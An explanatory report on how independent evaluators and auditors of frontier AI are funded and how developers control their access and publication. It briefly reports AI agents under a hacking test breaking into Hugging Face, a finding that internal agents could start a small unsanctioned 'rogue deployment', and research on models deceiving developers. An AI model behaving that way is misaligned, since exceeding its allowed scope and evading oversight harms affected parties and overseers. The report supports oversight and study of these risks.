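# Who pays for independent audits of frontier AI, and to whom do private evaluators answer?

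## What is a third-party audit of a frontier AI system, and who carries it out?

In a third-party audit of a frontier AI system, an organisation outside the company that built the system checks whether the company's claims about safety and security are true and whether its practices meet a standard. Frontier models are those at or near the highest capability available at the time, and the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. The auditor works from information the public cannot see, such as internal test results, records of who approved a release, and versions of a model without its safeguards. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues judged that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. Most outside scrutiny is narrower and consists of evaluations.

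An evaluation tests what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Researchers typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). If a model turns out to be good at hacking, its developer may make it refuse hacking requests from the general public. If a model lies, its developer may disclose this or postpone the release. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to be sure the results hold outside the test's specific settings. An auditor can use evaluations as evidence but also has to check, for example, whether the company ran the tests it described and whether it released the model it tested.

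People who work in testing and certification also sort assessments by who does them. In a first-party assessment, the maker checks its own product, as when a developer runs the in-house tests it reports in a "system card", the document that accompanies a new model. In a second-party assessment, someone with an interest in using the product checks it, as when a bank tries out a model before buying it. In a third-party assessment, the assessor neither makes the product nor plans to use it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, carried out a third-party assessment of OpenAI's Astra model before its public release in 2026.

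Some cases don't fit these categories well. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, so each company's outside tester was also a competitor. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes three jobs for outside assessors: confirming the developer's own tests, trying different methods on the same model, and supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks. An assessor who supplies staff is doing part of the developer's work, and the Forum concedes that such assignments are less about evaluating safety claims. Its report on outside assessments explicitly excludes auditing. Readers who see "third-party" in a system card therefore learn who employs the testers, but little about how thorough the testing was.

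### The organisations

Research nonprofits have done much of the third-party auditing so far. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests how far models can act on their own, SecureBio covers biological risks, and Transluce specialises in methods for examining a model's internal workings. These organisations are small. Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had between 21 and 50 staff around the end of 2025, and guessed that specialist nonprofits and government institutes together employed only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI.

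Companies sell similar services. Irregular, a security firm, tested the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, and Vals AI runs benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Apollo Research, best known for testing whether models deceive their users and developers, is harder to classify. Brundage and colleagues counted it among the nonprofits in January 2026, but its website now also offers a monitoring product called Watcher.

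Large consultancies entered the field later. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture staff would work inside the company as embedded evaluators, with access close to that of employees. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients. These firms may have an opening for political as well as technical reasons. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives regard the established evaluators as too closely tied to the top AI companies. However, Accenture already works with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's products in business.

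Governments also test models, mainly through the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In this report, "private evaluators" means evaluators outside government, whether nonprofit or commercial.

### From GPT-4 to the summer of 2026

Beth Barnes founded ARC Evals, the oldest of the private evaluators, after leaving OpenAI in the summer of 2022. She left partly because she thought a neutral outside organisation should develop evaluations, TIME reported in March 2024. ARC Evals was part of the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit. OpenAI gave the Center early access to GPT-4, and its testers examined whether the model could acquire money and computing power and copy itself. OpenAI's system card of March 2023 reported that the versions they tested, which did not include the final one, were ineffective at this.

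ARC Evals became an independent organisation, METR, in December 2023. TIME profiled it three months later, when it had 20 employees, and described it as the only safety-testing organisation that had yet partnered with leading AI companies. Its policy director, Chris Painter, said, "The evals are not ready."

At a summit in Britain in November 2023, countries including the United States and China declared that developers of the most powerful systems have a responsibility to test them for safety. British and American government institutes later tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. In December 2025 eight organisations, among them METR, Transluce and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards. But Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators still had only the access of an ordinary user, and that those with more access rarely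 had longer than a few weeks.

Demand jumped after July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a test of their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated the incident. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught it, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in that conclusion, since it had spent the preceding months preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But a test shortly before release does come too late to prevent harm that a model does during development.

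In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter. Among other things, they want embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers, a condition that Accenture might not meet. On 29 September the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary document at the White House that includes a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

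Only two months earlier, evaluators had been in a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Anthropic has since given METR employee-level access too, for a team of six. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the step but thought the team far too small, noting that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that legislators in California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits.

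### What a full audit would involve

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, is the most detailed proposal so far for what such audits should contain. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, a research institute for AI verification, and his co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Several of them would therefore gain work if developers or governments adopted the proposal. Not every author endorses every claim in the paper.

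Brundage and colleagues would give the auditor two tasks. One is to verify specific claims, for instance that a company followed its own release procedure. The other is to judge the company's systems and practices against its published policies, the applicable law and the best practice of the industry. They want audits to cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks or weapons development
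- behaviour that neither the developer nor the user intended
- theft of or tampering with models and data
- harms that grow out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot

The proposal departs furthest from current practice by having auditors assess the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part correctly and draws a false conclusion about the rest. An auditor might find the flagship product well controlled and never see an internal tool with wider permissions. A correct finding can also become outdated when the company loosens a filter the following week. Or the public product may be secure while the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are stored on a poorly guarded server, where a thief could take them and run the model without any safeguards. Brundage and colleagues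 would therefore have auditors examine computing hardware and internal decision-making along with the models. Hardware records matter because unaccounted-for computing power may point to an undisclosed training run.

Few audits could cover all this, so the paper grades them by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Duration | Main access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Rough cost |
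|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Intentional concealment; undisclosed systems | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of the system's internals; logs; interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Sophisticated fraud; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
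| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full view of all models; authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; short-notice inspections of facilities | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new evasion techniques | Several million dollars a year |

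Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to the costs. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the leading edge. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, though they thought both might become possible during 2027 with heavy investment. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models among the first AAL-1 audits. At this level the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, which is a serious limitation when the question is whether the company is telling the truth. Brundage and colleagues admit that, for this reason, AAL-1 engagements would not qualify as audits under the standards of some other fields.

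They set stricter independence requirements at higher levels. At every level, the fee must not depend on the findings. They consider that rule too weak by itself, since an auditor may still suspect that the next contract or grant of access depends on a favourable report. They would therefore bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit, keep auditing separate from consulting, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditor and developer. Audit firms should also avoid relying on any single client for much of their income. Other professions often set the limit at 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees, which may be unworkable in a field with so few possible clients.

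The paper requires the money to come from someone other than the audited company only at AAL-3. Developer-pays, in which the audited company chooses the evaluator and pays its fee, is therefore acceptable at AAL-1 and AAL-2, where the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. This means auditors have the least protection against financial pressure at the levels where they rely most on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues are uneasy about developer-pays at any level and called for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026, but they did not recommend a particular one.

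### Four decisions

Payment is only one way a developer can hold power over an evaluator. Any arrangement for outside scrutiny has to settle who selects the evaluator, who pays, who sets the scope of the work and the level of access, and who decides on publication. Different parties can make these decisions. In American financial auditing, for example, a listed company pays its auditor, but public authorities set the audit rules and can discipline auditors who do poor work.

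Frontier AI has no such division yet, and an evaluator that refuses a developer's money still needs the developer's cooperation. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of the companies' products. But it has disclosed, NPR reported, that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. SecureBio got less time to test Astra than it had agreed on with OpenAI. Funding from a foundation or a government would not solve either problem.

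One party can also choose the auditor while another pays. A public body could choose the auditor and bill the developer, or a donor could pay for an evaluator that the developer had picked. Some evaluators publish their full reports on their own websites, while some system cards do not even name the outside testers. Even if an evaluator is well funded and has full access, the developer could withhold its findings if the contract gave the developer the final say over publication.

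## Who pays the evaluators today?

Developers pay for most of the safety testing they report, because their own staff carry it out. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), traced every evaluation in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68 per cent were internal, leaving about 166 run by outside organisations, or roughly two per system card.

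There were few outside evaluators, and the same ones appeared in several developers' cards. Some had received money from a developer whose models they helped to evaluate. Their funders included philanthropies, companies and governments, but a small group of funders recurred significantly more often than expected by chance. That is unsurprising, since donors don't pick grantees at random, but it means many evaluators could lose income at the same time if a few of these funders withdrew their support.

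The map is preliminary and incomplete, because it covers only what evaluators and funders disclose and only the evaluations that a developer chose to cite. It also counts evaluations, which is a poor guide to spending because a quick benchmark run may count as much as a month of work by a team.

Fees are probably harder to trace than grants, because foundations usually announce their grants, whereas a contract can keep a fee secret. In the sample contract excerpts that accompany OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), confidential information includes the terms of the agreement. An assessor under such a contract would need OpenAI's permission to publish its fee. Developers may therefore provide a larger share of the money for outside evaluation than the map suggests.

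### Donations

METR is the best-known evaluator funded mainly by donations. It refuses money from developers, and its *Why donate?* also rules out donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding. The stricter rule closed a gap, since an employee who owns shares in a developer has a financial interest in what METR reports about it.

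The first large gift came from the Audacious Project, a group of donors convened by the conference organisation TED. In October 2024 it committed about $38 million to METR and the research institute RAND for a joint project on testing AI systems before release. RAND (2024) announced the gift without specifying how the two divided the money. METR names other donors, including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and people from the trading firm Jane Street, but does not give amounts.

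METR's income has grown quickly. CNBC (2026) reported from METR's tax filing that it received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The 2024 and 2026 figures are not strictly comparable, because donors may pay out a commitment over several years. But the new commitments are more than four times the roughly $15 million METR had said its main work could use well in 2026.

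Money then stopped being METR's main obstacle. In its earlier appeal, METR had said that fundraising partly limited its hiring, because it competes for staff with AI companies whose pay was rising steeply. By September 2026, its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* If the main shortage is of qualified people, new funding will at first mostly raise their pay or move them between evaluators.

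Other nonprofits have attracted large gifts too. FAR.AI, which studies how AI systems fail under attack, has secured over $30 million from multiple funders (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*), although it will spend part of the money on workshops and other events.

Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that developed the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, publishes how much its donors give, so its dependence on particular donors is easier to measure. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more, and those with stated amounts total about $50 million since 2022. About $48 million of this came from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), including $22.7 million in October 2026. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI safety funder bulletin* describes it as by far the biggest funder in AI safety. The eight other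 donors on Epoch AI's list could not together replace Coefficient Giving if it withdrew.

Relying on donors also exposes an evaluator to suspicion about who they are. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, publicly questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*. The same article says that some of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and has long supported AI safety research. Although none of this shows that a donor changed a finding, refusing developers' money will not satisfy critics who distrust an evaluator's donors.

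The free model use that METR accepts is a large exception to its refusal of payment. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, and long tests use many tokens. Developers give METR "significant free tokens", which it uses for its general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. In its earlier appeal, METR said that several companies provided free access even when it was not evaluating anything for them. METR can truthfully say that it takes no money, but OpenAI counts credits for using its models as a form of compensation.

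Donors could cover this cost as well. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $600,000 for its computing budget. METR may need much more, but after raising $71 million it could probably pay for a good part of its ordinary use. It would still depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

### Fees

Apollo Research takes the opposite view. In Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says that evaluators deserve fair compensation and that it generally asks those who commission its work to pay "fair market value". It attaches several conditions:

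- The payment may not depend on the outcome of the work.
- Apollo accepts no other grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- Staff with a financial interest in an organisation take no part in evaluating it.

The condition on grants is the most useful of these. An outsider can in principle compare a fee with the work done and notice if it looks too generous. A general grant can't be checked this way, and a developer could use one to reward a friendly evaluator without ever mentioning a report. "Fair market value" is harder to determine, because very few companies buy evaluations of frontier models and the market price is roughly what those few are willing to pay. Apollo itself treats fees as a temporary arrangement until the field has matured and other mechanisms look promising.

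SecureBio charges less, and less often. It asks some for-profit firms to cover the costs of an assessment and does other assessments without any funding. Every public report states which applied. If the payment covers only the extra cost of one assessment, SecureBio loses little when a developer doesn't come back. It has more to lose if "costs" include the salaries of permanent staff, which it must still pay after the contract ends.

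Epoch is funded by donations and commercial work. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and puts any profit into its mission, mainly its public research. Its listed engagements include evaluating models for Google DeepMind and xAI and developing FrontierMath with OpenAI. In 2026 Google DeepMind was also a client for a test of its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath, a benchmark that a rival developer, OpenAI, had helped bring about. Before accepting a project, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

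Epoch also invests part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI shares, within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that gains on these shares would give it more to spend in scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge for a research institute, but an auditor would find it harder to defend under the shareholding limits that Brundage and colleagues propose.

OpenAI says it offers compensation to all its third-party assessors, though some decline, "depending on their organizational philosophy". The compensation can be direct payment, help with the cost of using the models (such as credits), or both, and it never depends on the results. OpenAI says it pays to support the field's financial health, but it does not say how much. Its agreements require assessors to submit their work for approval before publication. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its embedded evaluators.

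Some grants reach researchers through the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025) reported that 11 recipients had received more than $5 million in total, after calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity and the evaluation of AI agents. The average of about half a million dollars per recipient can pay for a research project but could not sustain an organisation the size of METR.

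### Investors

Venture capital now funds several evaluators on a scale comparable to the largest donations. In August 2026 the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) led a $40 million round in Vals AI, at a valuation of $400 million. Vals' chief executive wrote in *Series A* (Krishnan, 2026) that revenue had already reached eight times the 2025 total and that the number of customers had doubled in six months. CNBC reports that the company has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year.

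Irregular, the security firm that tested GPT-5, raised $80 million in two rounds in 2025. Sequoia put in $30 million first, and a second round of about $50 million followed a few weeks later, Calcalist reported. Irregular (2025) put its annual revenue in the millions and said it works with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Gray Swan, a security company with roots at Carnegie Mellon University, raised $40 million. It appears as an evaluator in 11 recent system cards, according to RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure*. The three companies' rounds total $160 million, more than twice METR's commitments.

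Investors want a return, so an evaluator that takes their money has to find customers. Many of Vals's customers are businesses that use its results to choose which models to build on. Being paid by these businesses gives Vals a better incentive than being paid by developers, because the businesses lose money if the comparison is wrong. Vals also keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them.

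But business customers mainly want to know whether a model does useful work. *Investing in Vals* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) centred its case for the investment on this point, arguing that the important question for most users is whether AI is getting better at what they need it to do. Vals has also begun to publish benchmarks for more dangerous abilities, including one on cyberattacks. Still, a bank that wants a model for drafting contracts has little reason to pay for research into whether the model could escape its developer's control. Investors will probably finance that kind of testing only where developers or governments buy it.

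When developers are the customers, investors' money doesn't remove the usual conflict of interest and may worsen it. RegTech Analyst reported that Gray Swan would use its new capital partly to strengthen its relationships with frontier developers. Globes' *Israeli AI security lab Irregular raises $80m* reports that Irregular both tests models for cybersecurity risks and works on protecting them from attack. A company that does both could end up assessing defences it helped design.

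Investors in an evaluator also make money when it is sold, and the buyer may be a developer. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, as one of its first four embedded assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but the prospect of such a sale could matter far more to an evaluator's owners than any fee for a single assessment, and none of the rules on fees described above would cover it.

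### Governments

Governments pay private evaluators mainly through contracts and grants, which *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* treats as separate routes for developing new tests. Under a contract, an agency orders a particular service. Under a grant, an outside organisation develops the evaluation itself with public support and has more control over the work than it would under a contract.

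METR has income of both kinds. Its listed funders include the UK's AI Security Institute as well as foundations. It also has a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems, which METR calls a small part of its income. The office enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI, so METR is helping a regulator scrutinise companies that give METR free tokens. Epoch also worked for the European AI Office in 2026, and for the UK's science and technology ministry in 2024 and 2025. Neither nonprofit says how much these government bodies paid.

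In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed to develop new evaluations with Scale AI. Developers of any size could then volunteer to have Scale test their models and could choose whether to share the results with the institute. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing facilities, which would be slow and expensive.

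Scale's announcement mentions no public money. The institute contributed expertise and, above all, its name, which could help Scale attract customers. The government thus backs private testing, but the announcement doesn't specify who pays for each test. The announcement set out a plan and promised details for interested companies within weeks, so it isn't evidence that developers took up the offer.

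Private donors also help pay for public oversight. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, argues that CAISI, the UK institute and the European AI Office all need outside contractors or experts to carry out even their basic duties. In the first half of 2026 it made five grants, some to improve regulators' ability to test models and others to make the public institutions involved more durable. Donors may therefore have covered part of the cost of an evaluation published under a government's name.

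The evaluators whose finances are easiest to compare differ widely in what they accept:

| Evaluator | Income | Stated policy |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations; a small contract with the European AI Office; free tokens from developers | No funding from AI companies and no gifts from frontier developers' employees |
| Apollo Research | Fees from those who commission its work | Fair market value; no pay that depends on the outcome; no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates |
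| SecureBio | Payment of costs in some assessments, none in others | No pay that depends on the results; every public report discloses whether there was funding |
| Epoch AI | Donations, mostly from Coefficient Giving; work for developers, governments and other firms | Prices at least equal to consultants'; disclosure of research sponsorship; editorial independence as a test for new projects |
| Vals AI | Venture capital; sales to customers | Private test sets; its funding announcement contains no rule on developers' money |

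### Should evaluators charge developers?

The first argument for charging fees is fairness. Frontier developers have raised tens of billions of dollars, and their products create the need for testing. If a charity tests those products for free, its donors are in effect subsidising some of the richest companies in the world. Epoch says it sets its prices to avoid subsidising its partners by accident.

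Fees can also grow with the amount of work. A developer that releases twice as many models needs twice as many assessments and can pay for them, but a foundation's budget doesn't grow to match. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support too unpredictable and too small to sustain a large field. METR's recent success with donors only partly answers this concern, because METR is the most prominent evaluator and a newcomer relying on donations would have to compete with it for the same few donors.

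Apollo adds that evaluators should model themselves on larger, well-established industries. Frontier AI evaluators already charge their clients, as financial auditors do, but without the same public supervision. The comparison therefore supports charging clients only once a regulator is in place.

METR's case for refusing fees rests on the kind of work it does, which includes judging developers' arguments that their own models are safe. These arguments increasingly depend on fine details of how a model was trained. Outsiders can often rerun a benchmark if they doubt the score, but few could repeat METR's judgement of a safety argument, partly because they would need the same confidential information. Readers have to take much of that judgement on trust, and a fee from the developer would give them a reason to doubt it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told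 CNBC that an auditor has to ask whether its business will dry up after an unfavourable report.

Independent funding also lets an evaluator choose its own research questions. METR ran a randomised trial which found that experienced programmers consistently overestimate how much AI tools help them. A company that sells such tools would probably not have commissioned that study. METR says independent funding has been crucial for pursuing the most promising research. This benefit would remain even if every evaluator paid by an AI company reported its results honestly.

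METR seems to have lost little access by refusing fees. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of the company's first embedded assessors, alongside Apollo, which normally asks for payment. But METR could afford to refuse fees because it had donors, and an evaluator without donors would have to charge developers or close.

Fees from a developer are easiest to defend for well-specified tests that a second organisation could repeat, particularly if the evaluator publishes what it was paid, and hardest to defend for investigations of the developer's own conduct. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face attack. Payment would have made the report much easier to dismiss.

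## What do developers control besides the fee?

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still has to sign an agreement before it sees anything confidential, and the agreement can restrict what it tells the public. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with the organisations that test its models before release. Under one of them, a tester may use its results for non-commercial research and publication if it reveals no confidential information without advance permission and OpenAI first approves the text in writing.

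The definitions make these conditions stricter than they look. Confidential information includes whatever the tester produces under the contract, so the tester's findings are confidential from the start. Everything an unreleased model writes is also confidential, and a model counts as unreleased if the public can't use it on the day the tester wants to publish. If OpenAI cancelled a release because of what a tester found, the tester would still need OpenAI's permission to describe the findings.

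A second excerpt is less restrictive. Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers don't need approval to publish non-commercial work on publicly available versions of a model. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual contracts may differ.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Both are legitimate concerns, but a developer could send corrections and let the evaluator decide what to do with them. The excerpts give OpenAI the final decision on publication and don't list the grounds on which it may refuse. OpenAI points to reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular that were published after its review. These show that review can end in publication, but an outsider can't know whether OpenAI blocked or softened anything else.

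### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had better publication terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but lacked the means to make it highly robust.

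Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the unedited text in which a model works through a problem). The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. No company had the right to approve the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

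Two other terms favoured the companies. A company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it had approved the release of some of its information. Readers who see four companies named therefore can't tell whether a fifth withdrew after reading its private report. The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR flagged this only where it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement.

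METR said that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this influenced both the offer of a silent exit and how hard it resisted redactions. It also said that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Without the exit, some of the four companies might have refused to join, and METR could not compel them.

The right to publish without approval did not extend to METR's other work. In June 2026, about five weeks after the report came out, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. Lawyers can check a text for trade secrets, but it is less clear what communications staff contribute to a review for confidentiality and accuracy, since their usual job is to protect the company's image.

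### Days on site

Developers also decide how long an evaluator stays. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first gave two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit two days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

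In a separate exercise that summer, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to examine its system for monitoring its own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the two researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

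METR therefore saw more of OpenAI's systems than it had for the Frontier Risk Report but could publish less. OpenAI had some reason to insist on this limit, because detailing a monitoring system's gaps would help anyone who wanted to evade it. But METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's repairs, and readers of the summary have even less evidence for judging them.

Government testers can face limits too. After OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests, the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration. As Transformer complained in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

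### Pledges of employee-level access

Embedded evaluation was supposed to remove many of these limits. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called on all frontier developers to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The evaluators would report incidents, assess alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend), and check whether a company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Sam Altman said OpenAI would give outside evaluators similar access. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

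Six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic appointed Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) is much clearer about access than about publication. The company offers evaluators access "comparable to an employee's", so that they can observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to staff. But Anthropic concedes in the same post that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report what they find.

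Anthropic said it was paying Accenture directly because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over the next five years in building capacity for such evaluations.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is not exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported that Anthropic said it would bring in other evaluators and that Accenture would work with other developers. Other clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, and a second evaluator could contradict Accenture's findings. When Accenture's appointment became public, Anthropic was already in talks with METR, which would use its own funding.

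The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on embedded evaluation, published the same day as the Accenture announcement, is much more specific about publication. Its signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and direct, unfiltered communication with company boards. They would let companies redact reports only temporarily, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. They also want protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that evaluators can count on even after they publish unflattering conclusions.

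The letter's signatories also ask for the access that senior staff have when they carry out comparable risk assessments. "Employee-like" access could be quite restricted, since an ordinary employee may see little beyond their own team's work.

The condition on other commercial business still allows a developer to pay for the evaluation itself, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. Anthropic's fee to Accenture could therefore meet the condition as written, but Accenture's work promoting Anthropic's products probably would not.

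In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the Forum's own members are closely tied to the AI industry and to charities associated with effective altruism. He cites the evaluation group Guidelight, whose chief executive once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. The letter asks evaluators to disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest, but its minimum conditions contain no specific rule on past employment or donors. The people who wrote the conditions stood to benefit from them, though that doesn't make the conditions wrong. The conditions would count against a large consultancy with many corporate clients but allow nonprofits such as METR and Transluce, whose staff were among the signatories.

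The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document that six technology companies signed on 29 September, did not bring embedded evaluation closer to a common standard. Its clause on outside scrutiny lets a company choose either an auditor or an evaluator. The two may do very different work, and a company could plausibly claim to satisfy the clause with a narrow set of tests. In October, CNBC still described the funding, level of access and reporting structure as open questions.

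### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the time of the signing, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

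Balesni similarly said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In their open letter, the three researchers said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

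OpenAI says its investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had all broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its first statement, OpenAI accused them of mishandling information "outside established company procedures", according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. On 9 October, it added that it had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their letter. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and declined to give details of individual cases. OpenAI also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, in the same statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

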